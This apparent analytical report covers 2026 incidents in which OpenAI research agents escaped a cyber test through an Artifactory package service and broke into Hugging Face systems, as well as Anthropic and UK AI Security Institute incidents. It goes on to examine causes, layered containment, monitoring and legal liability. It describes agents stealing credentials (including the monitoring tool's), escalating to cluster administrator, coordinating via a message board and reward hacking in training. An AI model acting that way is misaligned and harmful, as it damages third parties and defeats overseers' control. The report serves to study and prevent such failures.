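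Agents using the research model got further. trackr.live's *Valid Credentials and Overbroad Grants* (2026) explains that a machine could use its identity to get credentials for a storage service that had permission to create containers anywhere in the cluster. Nothing blocked containers that could control the machine they ran on. The machine's own permissions were narrow, but its access to the storage service's credentials made its effective permissions much broader.

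Other choices increased how much a single stolen credential could expose. One stored object held 136 keys, so anyone able to read it could get them all. One key belonged to a service with full administrator rights on several clusters. According to Delinea, Hugging Face found that the agents became administrators of two clusters within one second. OpenAI describes slightly narrower access, with administrator-level access to one connected cluster and a powerful container in another. Either way, separate credentials for each cluster would have limited a stolen key's reach much more.

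The agents also gained write access to some of Hugging Face's private code and proposed a change to it. trackr.live reports that an execution policy prevented malicious edits to the scripts that build the company's software, and no change shipped. This check was useful because it applied even to requests with valid credentials.

### Would hardening the metadata service have helped?

The agents first tried a familiar server-side request forgery (SSRF) attack at Hugging Face. According to Delinea, they pointed the dataset software at the metadata service's address, and the application's allowlist rejected the request. This ordinary check stopped the attack that IMDSv2 was designed to stop.

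Once the agents could run code in a container, they no longer needed the dataset software to make the request, because containers could reach the metadata service and get the machine's credentials. Datadog Security Labs' *EKS cluster allows pods to steal worker nodes' AWS credentials* describes this access as a common default on Amazon's managed Kubernetes service. Hugging Face blocked it for all its containers only after the incident, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026).

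Neither Delinea nor noze states whether the machines required IMDSv2. IMDSv2's token requirement would have made little difference, because code in the container could have requested a token. Its limit on how far a reply can travel might have mattered more. But AWS recommends a looser limit for machines that host containers, so an owner could have required IMDSv2, followed that advice and still left the credentials within the container's reach.

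Directly blocking access to the cloud metadata API is therefore safer for containers that do not need the machine's credentials. Microsoft's *Restricting cloud metadata API access* recommends using network rules to do this, and also limiting how far a reply can travel. Delinea considers the block the most valuable change in the chain. It would have closed an important route from one container to the rest of the cluster.

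Blocking metadata access might not have ended the intrusion. The file leak had already exposed other cloud keys and a database password, and each container had its own cluster credential. A block on containers would also have done little against an agent that controlled the machine itself. Hugging Face needed both the metadata block and narrower roles, because either one alone would have left the agents with something to use.

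### Alerts without an effective response

OpenAI's first warning came in May, when the team noticed forbidden internet access 46 days before the agents ran code at Hugging Face. On 27 June a security tool detected agents scanning the research network. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym and saw that agents were using Artifactory to communicate and reach other systems. The on-call staff decided they did not need to stop the test.

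After the outage in July, OpenAI fixed the flaws it had found but did not recognise how important the message board was. Agents were back on the internet within about a day of the restart. The repairs were sensible, but OpenAI assumed that the main problem was a particular set of flaws. The agents still had a strong incentive to look for more and a way to share what they found.

Hugging Face had a similar problem with its response. Its detection system connected the signs of the attack but did not raise the alert's priority or call the staff on duty, according to trackr.live. Much of the intrusion took place over a weekend. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day.

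OpenAI says its current monitoring of models' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. That would probably have been early enough to stop the attack, if someone had acted on the alert. In June, an alert reached the right people, but they let the test continue.

### An open network and a deliberate connection

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to examine its own tests. On 30 July it reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Delinea says these were the production systems of three organisations and that the models used techniques as basic as exploiting weak passwords. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of its tests.

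| | OpenAI, July | Anthropic, reported 30 July | UK Institute, reported 4 August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet access | Blocked, with a way around | Open by mistake | Open on purpose |
| Cyber safeguards | Off or reduced | Off | Off |
| Did the model have to break out? | Yes | No | No |

These differences affect which control would have helped. OpenAI needed a package service that agents could not use to reach the wider internet. In Anthropic's case, somebody needed to check that the outside company running the test environment had closed the network. A stronger sandbox would not have blocked a connection it was set to allow.

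The Institute's case is harder because the model was supposed to have internet access. An allowlist could have confined it if the permitted targets were known in advance. A test that needs the open internet would have to rely more on the model's judgement and on a monitor that can stop the model. Before outside testers give a pre-release model internet access, Anthropic now works with them to decide whether they can reliably detect and halt such a run.

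Anthropic admitted that it had been "largely relying on a single layer of defense", the configuration of the test environment. It had also needed clear limits in the prompt, a check that the sandbox was closed, and monitoring that could intervene during the test. This is consistent with Anthropic's earlier advice to contain agents through the environment first, but it shows that even a firm limit can't be relied on until someone has confirmed that it is in place.

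### Why did the models overstep?

OpenAI attributes its agents' behaviour to impossible tasks, persistence and messages from other agents acting together. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved. Those unsolved tasks made up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. The figures fit OpenAI's explanation well, although an unsolved task is not necessarily impossible. Agents that could not complete their work properly kept searching for another way to get a passing score.

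Training had also rewarded this kind of search. In one exercise, an agent had to recreate a program without seeing the original. It used a flaw in the exercise to obtain the original, submitted an exact copy and was rewarded. Both this kind of cheating and attempts to probe the surrounding systems became more common during the training runs that contributed to the incident.

In a somewhat different preliminary account, Anthropic identifies motivated reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence to fit what it already believes, and recklessness in pursuit of a narrow goal. In the July incidents, the models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access. When the models found real websites, they may have treated the sites as part of a simulation. One fictional target had the same name as a real site.

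The false statement in the prompt only partly excuses the models, because OpenAI's agents often recognised that they were attacking a real company. As of 31 August, Anthropic had not established how far its own models realised that the systems were real, so it was still unclear how much of their behaviour was confusion and how much was disregard for the consequences.

Anthropic has better evidence on the effects of training. It deliberately trained a model on 80 environments in which cheating was possible, then tested it in simulations based partly on the summer's incidents. The model tried to break out of its simulated sandbox and attack other systems. The same model before this training misbehaved less, as did several of Anthropic's public models.

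That comparison makes a causal link fairly convincing, although another language model simulated all the tool calls and the training environments were unusually bad. Real training also contains such environments, but fewer of them. When Anthropic froze changes to its training environments for about a month in April, it found problems in more than 10% of them. Human reviewers had also dismissed some correct warnings as false alarms. Anthropic does not consider cheating the only cause, but both companies' evidence suggests that fixing broken tasks improves safety as well as test results.

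### Repairs at each layer

| Layer | OpenAI's changes | Anthropic's changes |
|---|---|---|
| Model | More training against unauthorised access and cheating | Better checks on training tasks; explicit limits in test prompts |
| Harness | Wider monitoring of reasoning and tool use, with urgent alerts to staff | A classifier that blocks attempts to escape and ends the task |
| Environment | Virtual machines; two separate layers of network isolation | Stronger sandboxes; no internet by default in cyber tests |

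OpenAI removed Artifactory from the research containers. High-risk work can no longer access the internet, either directly or through another service, although some of it can use a controlled store of cached web content. These changes go further than July's repairs because they remove the service that acted on the agent's behalf, as well as the flaws OpenAI knew about. OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model on 25 July.

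Its new monitoring system is meant to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting a concern. Staff are expected to pause the work if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. An hour would have been fast enough to interrupt the July campaign, in which the agents took almost 13 hours to get from one container to controlling machines across several clusters, but it would be too slow to prevent an individual theft. Anthropic's new classifier can act sooner because it blocks a suspicious tool call before the call runs.

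Anthropic paused external cyber tests of pre-release models until it had set new conditions for partners that test models with reduced safeguards. By default, the sandbox may connect only to the model, and the keys for that connection stay outside the sandbox. Partners should verify these settings before every test and confirm that the task can be solved. They should also ask the model to try to escape beforehand, under close supervision and without internet access.

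One of the easiest changes is to reword prompts. Anthropic recommends "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". If the network is open by mistake, the second wording is false and may lead the model to doubt that anything it encounters is real. The first is still a clear instruction.

Hugging Face closed the flaws in its dataset software, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced credentials and tightened the rules on which containers may run. Neither Hugging Face nor the two AI developers have published a test of how often the new controls fail. Anthropic reviewed its recent internal tests and found no escapes from its sandboxes. It did find models exploiting various configuration mistakes, but none of these compromised outside systems. As of 31 August, it was also planning an independent review with METR.

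### What happens when two layers are off?

To illustrate how much the missing safeguards could matter, suppose the model, the harness and the environment each miss 1 harmful attempt in 20. If their failures are independent, meaning that a miss by one layer doesn't change the chance of a miss by another, an attempt gets past all three with probability (1/20)<sup>3</sup>, or 1 in 8,000. Over 1,200 attempts, the chance of at least one breach is 1 − (1 − 1/8,000)<sup>1,200</sup>, or about 14%.

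With two layers off, each attempt has a 1 in 20 chance of success. The remaining layer works as well as before, but 1,200 attempts would now produce about 60 breaches, and at least one is practically certain.

Keeping all three layers on is not enough if they tend to fail together. Suppose that when the first layer misses an attempt, the second has a 50% chance of missing it too, and that when both miss it, the third also has a 50% chance of missing it. An attempt then succeeds with probability 1/20 × 1/2 × 1/2, or 1 in 80. Over 1,200 attempts, a breach is again almost certain, even though each layer may look just as reliable when tested separately.

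Several things caused safeguards to fail together in OpenAI's incident. A single decision about how to run the test removed safeguards from both the model and the harness. Artifactory connected agents to one another as well as to the internet. On 19 July, agents obtained 956 secrets from OpenAI's own cloud systems, including credentials for the security tool that was monitoring them. An agent that found a way through could also tell hundreds of others, so their attempts were not independent.

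OpenAI now calls for overlapping controls that do not depend on one another. For an agent with a shell, this could mean a sandbox on one machine, a network limit that the machine cannot change, and a monitor whose credentials are stored elsewhere. Three controls that all rely on the same package service would give much less protection than three independent ones.

### When the model changes

A layer's failure rate also depends on the model it has to contain. The research model that drove the break-in was about the same size as GPT-5.6 Sol, but OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to work with other agents. Its agents also found and used previously unknown flaws in Artifactory.

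An environment that has contained one model may therefore fail to contain the next, so owners need to repeat their tests with each new model. OpenAI recommends that organisations continuously test their limits with their own AI agents, because gaps also appear when people change the environment. It warns that outside attackers may soon use groups of agents too, in attacks more sophisticated than July's.

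Two things helped the agents in July: their safeguards were off or reduced, and more than five days passed between their reaching the internet and Hugging Face cutting them off. The incident does not show how they would have fared against a security team that responded on the first day. Still, it makes hardening alone look less dependable and strengthens the case for keeping valuable credentials off any network that a highly capable agent can reach.

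## Who is responsible when a limit was missing?

Whoever deploys an agent should be responsible for what they let it reach, and whoever makes a product should be responsible for an unsafe default that most customers will never change. US law has not resolved either point. After the Capital One breach, a regulator penalised the bank, but the claims against Amazon ended in a settlement before a judge decided them. The cases over the agent break-ins of 2026 have just begun.

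### Shared responsibility in the cloud

Cloud providers divide security work with their customers under the shared responsibility model. Amazon handles what it calls security "of" the cloud, meaning the buildings, the hardware and the software that runs its services. The customer handles security "in" the cloud, which includes its own programs, firewall rules, data and permissions. The division depends on the product. A customer who rents a plain virtual machine has to update the operating system, but Amazon does this for a customer who rents a managed database.

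The model works well when a fault is clearly on one side, but both sides had a part in the metadata service. Amazon designed and ran it, while the customer chose which role to attach to a machine and which programs to run on it.

According to AWS, customers in March 2019 could protect the service by narrowing the role or writing a firewall rule on the machine itself. They could not require a token or switch the service off until Amazon added those options in November.

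### The dispute after Capital One

Amazon told Krebs on Security that a misconfigured firewall had caused the intrusion, not the underlying infrastructure. It also listed services that could have helped, such as one that finds unneeded permissions and one that flags unusual data transfers. Most of these were optional extras. Evan Johnson, a security manager at the internet company Cloudflare, complained that server-side request forgery (SSRF) was a well-known problem and that Amazon's platform had no built-in protection against it. He acknowledged that adding such protection could break a lot of existing software.

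Senator Ron Wyden made the case against Amazon in an August 2019 letter to its chief executive, Jeff Bezos. According to GeekWire, Wyden accepted that one company's configuration error naturally draws attention to that company. But he argued that if several companies make similar errors, it is time to ask whether the technology should be safer and whether its maker shares the blame. This is a good argument, because a provider can see a pattern across thousands of customers that no single customer can see.

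In October, Wyden and Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, to investigate Amazon. They argued that Amazon "knew, or should have known" about the weakness (Office of Senator Ron Wyden, *Wyden and Warren to FTC*), and pointed out that Google and Microsoft already had mandatory protections against SSRF (CIO Dive). They also released an August 2018 email that appeared to warn Amazon about the problem (American Banker, *Senators ask FTC to probe Amazon actions in Capital One breach*).

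Amazon replied that SSRF was only one of several steps the intruder took after getting in, and that the intruder could have used other methods instead (PubKGroup's *Senators push for FTC probe into Amazon over Capital One*). Whether Amazon is right depends on how much control the intruder had over the server, which is unclear from the public record.

Capital One's regulator fined the bank $80 million in 2020. The regulator's order concerned the bank's own controls, so it doesn't show how much responsibility, if any, Amazon bore.

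### What the court decided about Amazon

People whose data leaked filed more than 60 lawsuits, which ended up before one federal court in Virginia. In September 2020 the judge let much of the case against both companies continue. Mealey's (2020) reported that claims of negligence, breach of contract and unjust enrichment survived in part or in full. Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Can’t Avoid Consumer Claims From Capital One Cloud Hack* (2020) opened by stating that Amazon "can't avoid liability", which overstates the ruling, because at that stage a judge assumes the alleged facts are true and decides only whether they would support a claim.

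Both companies then disputed whether they owed these people a duty of care. They argued that Virginia's negligence law had so far covered only physical injury, not financial loss, according to Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Joins Capital One to Question Court's Cloud Hack Ruling* (2020). The judge refused to reconsider but later referred the question to the Virginia Supreme Court, which declined to take it.

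Amazon next asked for summary judgment, a ruling in its favour without a trial. The plaintiffs replied that Amazon had assumed a duty to take reasonable care and should have known about the threats to the bank's data (MLex's *Plaintiffs argue Amazon, Capital One can't escape data breach case* (2021)). The judge heard a day of argument in September 2021 but had not ruled when the parties agreed to settle that December.

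The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia's *Order and Judgment Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2022) approved a $190 million fund for about 98 million people. That is less than $2 each before legal fees, although someone with losses from the breach could claim up to $25,000. Capital One also agreed to change its security practices. The court noted that approving a settlement does not decide the underlying claims, so there is no finding on whether Amazon was negligent.

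A later case suggests that suppliers can't count on early dismissal. Accellion sold file-transfer software to organisations, and was sued by people whose data was exposed through it. In October 2024 a federal court in California found it plausible that Accellion owed those people a duty of care, according to Inside Class Actions' *California federal court finds plaintiffs plausibly alleged that cloud solution company owed* (2024). That ruling also came before any trial.

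### Amazon's claim that IMDSv1 was "fully secure"

AWS released IMDSv2 in November 2019, a month after the senators' letter to the FTC and while lawsuits were pending. In the announcement, AWS called the old version, IMDSv1, "fully secure" and promised to keep supporting it. It recommended requiring IMDSv2 for "added security" but left both versions on, for customers who were comfortable with their existing protection.

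IMDSv1 worked as Amazon had designed it, but in the same announcement Amazon described four kinds of mistake that could expose it to outsiders. "Fully secure" is therefore accurate only if customers' foreseeable mistakes don't count, which is how the shared responsibility model treats them when read literally.

Amazon may have had a legal reason for the wording. US courts generally don't let plaintiffs use a later safety improvement to prove negligence, but a public statement that the old product was unsafe could have been more damaging. Either way, the wording gave customers less reason to change a setting that most were already inclined to leave alone.

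### Who can change which control?

Running an agent usually involves more parties than renting a server does. The table shows what each party can change, what it gives up if a limit is stricter, and what it could lose if the limit is missing.

| Party | Controls it can change | Cost of a stricter limit | Likely loss without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Training; classifiers; access to models with fewer safeguards | Testing; customers annoyed by refusals | Reputation; lawsuits |
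| Harness maker | Tools; approval rules; whether the sandbox starts switched on | Engineering; broken tools | Reputation; lawsuits |
| Cloud or tool provider | Defaults; how narrow a credential can be | Support for customers whose software breaks | Often little |
| Deploying organisation | Roles; network rules; data within reach; monitoring | Staff time; slower work | Repairs; penalties; claims |
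| User | The task; shared folders; approvals | Attention | Their own data and work |

None of these parties can do the others' jobs. A bank can't retrain a model, and the model's developer can't tell which of the bank's roles are too broad. Users have the fewest options. For example, someone using Claude Cowork in January 2026 could choose which folder to share, but only Anthropic could change the proxy rule that let files leave through Anthropic's API.

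The fourth column helps explain why providers can be slow to tighten defaults. They pay for the change and deal with the complaints, while most of the benefit goes to customers. Contracts can reinforce this. Mark Bartholomew, a law professor quoted by GeekWire, thought Amazon and Capital One probably had an agreement making the bank liable for a breach. Such an agreement can be fair to two large companies that negotiated it. The people who applied for credit cards had no part in it and could not have changed any of the controls.

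One company can also have several of these roles. In July 2026 OpenAI trained the models, ran the harness and the network, and decided to run the test, so it can't reasonably pass much of the responsibility to a customer or user.

### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the break-in at Hugging Face. He relies on a state law against unfair or deceptive business practices and on public nuisance law, which covers harm to rights that a whole community shares. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* presents its facts "based on information and belief", a standard phrase for things a plaintiff believes but has not yet proved.

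| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents escaped a test and broke into Hugging Face | OpenAI acknowledges this |
| OpenAI removed safeguards for the test | OpenAI acknowledges this |
| OpenAI ignored or missed warning signs | OpenAI has described alerts in May and June; how to judge its response is in dispute |
| OpenAI lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing | Bonta says OpenAI told his office this |
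| The attack was "entirely foreseeable" | Allegation |
| OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards | Allegation |
| OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance | Allegation |

The warnings OpenAI had in May and June are strong evidence that an escape was foreseeable. It is less clear that anyone could have predicted an attack on Hugging Face in particular. A court may not require the target to have been foreseeable, but it will have to decide how specific the warnings needed to be.

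OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The gap between 27 and 80 looks bad, but it is hard to interpret without details of the other incidents, which Bonta complains OpenAI has refused to provide. Some of those incidents may have been minor, or the two totals may use different definitions.

In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), an OpenAI spokesperson says the lawsuit appears to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. The spokesperson also points to the reports and stronger safeguards that followed the incident. Anthropic's incidents support the first point, but neither point shows whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate in July.

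Bonta wants a court to order changes to OpenAI's practices, make the company give up any profits from the alleged violations, and impose penalties of $2,500 per violation on each of the two defendants. If 80 incidents counted as one violation each, the penalties would total only $400,000. The total could be far higher if the court counted each person misled as a violation, but the order to change practices would probably matter more to a company of OpenAI's size.

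Bonta also argues that the public should not have to bear the cost of protecting itself from AI companies' unsafe experiments. His argument is persuasive for the break-in itself, because Hugging Face gained nothing from OpenAI's test and had no say in how OpenAI ran it. But Hugging Face needed narrower roles anyway, since a human intruder could have used the same credentials. It is reasonable to expect OpenAI to pay for the harm its agents caused and Hugging Face to keep its systems secure. Hugging Face seems to have accepted its share of the responsibility, because it published and repaired its weaknesses.

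### Other inquiries

Other states are investigating too. Alabama issued a subpoena in August, according to the Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026), and a coalition of 15 states has demanded information. OpenAI was testing an experimental model internally, but the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* says the company "released" it in July. The difference matters because many product safety rules apply only once a company puts a product on the market.

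The FTC has subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic, a spokesperson confirmed in CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. Curi (2026), in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, reports that each company received 50 pages of demands covering security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. The FTC has since demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives and from individuals at other AI companies. Anthropic has warned investors that the inquiry could lead to significant costs and changes in how it designs its models. The FTC has not announced any finding against either company.

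The FTC can act against deceptive or unfair practices. Under US law, a practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid, and the practice's benefits don't outweigh that injury. That test would suit a case about unsafe defaults well, because it depends partly on whether the injured people could have protected themselves. A deception case would depend more on what the companies had promised.

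### Anthropic's conditions for outside testers

Responsibility was more divided in the three incidents that Anthropic reported in July, because an outside company ran the test environment. Anthropic says that its internal security "was not a contributing factor". This resembles Amazon's reply after the Capital One breach, but unlike Amazon, Anthropic also admitted that it had failed by relying so heavily on that environment.

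Anthropic has now asked every organisation that tests its pre-release models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of practices. They apply in full when a partner runs cyber tests with its own harness, sandbox or agents. As well as isolating and checking the environment, the partner must do the following:

- State in every prompt which targets and actions are in scope.
- Monitor the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic throughout the test.
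- Give the monitor the same statement of scope, so that it can end the test and alert a person if the model goes beyond it.

Anthropic follows the same practices in its own tests. It does not require them of customers who use models with safeguards, such as Claude Fable 5, but it is preparing similar rules for partners with access to Mythos 5.

This is a sensible division of work. The partner knows its own network and can check it before each test, while Anthropic decides who gets a model without safeguards and can refuse anyone who won't meet the conditions. The main weakness is that the practices rely on partners keeping their commitments. A partner could confirm in good faith that its network is closed and be wrong. Anthropic could reduce that risk by testing the connection itself before supplying the model.

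### What EU law and US standards bodies expect

The EU's AI Act assigns duties by role. A provider develops an AI system or model and puts it on the market under its own name. A deployer uses a system in its work. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models must test them for serious risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models and the infrastructure they run on.

The Act sets other duties for uses it classes as high-risk, such as screening job applications with an agent. The provider must design the system to resist attacks and allow human oversight. The deployer must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it and keep its logs. A deployer that substantially modifies a high-risk system also takes on the provider's duties. These rules were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed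 delaying many of them, to December 2027 for uses such as hiring.

The Act leaves some gaps for agents. An ordinary coding agent usually doesn't count as high-risk, however much access it has. The Act also generally excludes research and testing before a product reaches the market, so it is uncertain how far it would cover a test like OpenAI's in July.

Two other EU laws deal more directly with missing limits. The Cyber Resilience Act requires makers of digital products to ship them with secure default settings. Most of its duties start in December 2027. It could cover a harness that a developer installs on a laptop, but it mostly excludes standalone cloud services, so it would probably not have covered Amazon's metadata service.

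The revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product from 9 December 2026. A maker of defective software owes an injured person the same compensation even if a hacker also contributed to the harm. Individuals can claim for injury, damaged property and destroyed or corrupted data, but businesses can't claim for their losses, so Hugging Face could not have used the directive against OpenAI.

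US standards are mostly voluntary. In its 2023 AI risk framework, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asks organisations to document who is responsible for which risks, including risks from outside suppliers. In August 2025 it proposed separate sets of security controls for organisations that use agents and for AI developers. In 2023 the cybersecurity agency CISA urged software makers to take responsibility for their customers' security outcomes. It suggested that they ship products in a secure state and publish a "loosening guide" explaining the risks of each relaxation, instead of a guide to hardening an insecure product. A company doesn't break the law by ignoring this advice, but a plaintiff could cite it as evidence of what reasonable care looks like.

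### Should the cheapest preventer or the deployer be responsible?

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that accident law should minimise the combined cost of accidents and of preventing them. One way is to make the party that can prevent an accident at the lowest cost pay for it, which gives that party a reason to prevent it. Under a rival principle, the duty falls on whoever controls the deployment, because they chose to use the system and decided what it could access.

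The two principles often agree:

| Missing limit | Cheapest preventer | Who controlled the deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow role for Capital One's firewall | Capital One | Capital One |
| Containment of OpenAI's July test | OpenAI | OpenAI |
| Closed network in Anthropic's outside tests | The testing company | The testing company |
| Session token before November 2019 | Amazon | Capital One |
| IMDSv1 switched off on new machines after 2019 | Probably Amazon | The machine's owner |
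| Narrow default role on AgentCore | Probably Amazon | The customer |

They disagree when a customer runs the system but the maker controls the options. The control principle gives a poor answer for the session token. Capital One could not have turned on a protection that didn't exist, although it could still have narrowed the role's permissions.

A practical advantage of the control principle is that it is usually easy to find out who deployed a system. It can be hard to identify the party that could have prevented the harm at the lowest cost, because each party knows its own costs best and has a reason to exaggerate them. A court may need years of evidence to compare those costs.

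### Insecure defaults

Defaults are the hardest case because both sides have good arguments. The best argument for holding the owner responsible is that Amazon offered a safer setting, recommended it, and could not tell which customers' software would break without the old one. Many businesses choose a provider partly because it doesn't break working software. If a provider has to pay whenever a customer leaves a setting unchanged, it will raise prices for everyone, and careful customers will be paying for other people's carelessness.

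The best argument for holding the maker responsible is that it can make one decision on behalf of thousands of customers who may never have heard of the setting. A simple example with invented numbers shows what this depends on. Suppose a provider has 10,000 customers:

- **Unsafe default:** Each customer spends $500 to learn about the risk, check its software and, if nothing would break, change the setting. The total is $5 million.
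- **Safe default:** The provider spends $1 million on the change. If a share *s* of customers have software that breaks, each of those spends $4,000 finding the problem and switching the setting back. The total is $1 million + $40 million × *s*.

The same customers end up protected either way. The safe default is cheaper if *s* is below 10%. It costs $3 million if *s* is 5% and $13 million if *s* is 30%. The calculation makes the unsafe default look better than it is, because it assumes that every customer acts, and most owners of Amazon machines did not act for years.

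This suggests treating old and new machines differently. Many machines still used IMDSv1 in 2024, and switching it off everywhere at once could have caused a lot of damage, so Amazon was right to be careful with existing machines. The owner of a new machine is more likely to discover a problem during setup, before anything important depends on it. That makes it harder to justify Amazon's four-year wait before the quickest way to create a machine in its web console required IMDSv2.

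The same reasoning applies to AgentCore's broad default role, since AgentCore was a new product with few existing customers to protect. Amazon eventually narrowed that role, which suggests it could have done so earlier without too much difficulty.

With a safe default, the customer's share of the responsibility is clearer. A customer who turns off a protection should answer for the result if the product explained the risk plainly. But a maker that called the old setting "fully secure" has little basis for blaming customers who never saw that setting, because they didn't choose it.
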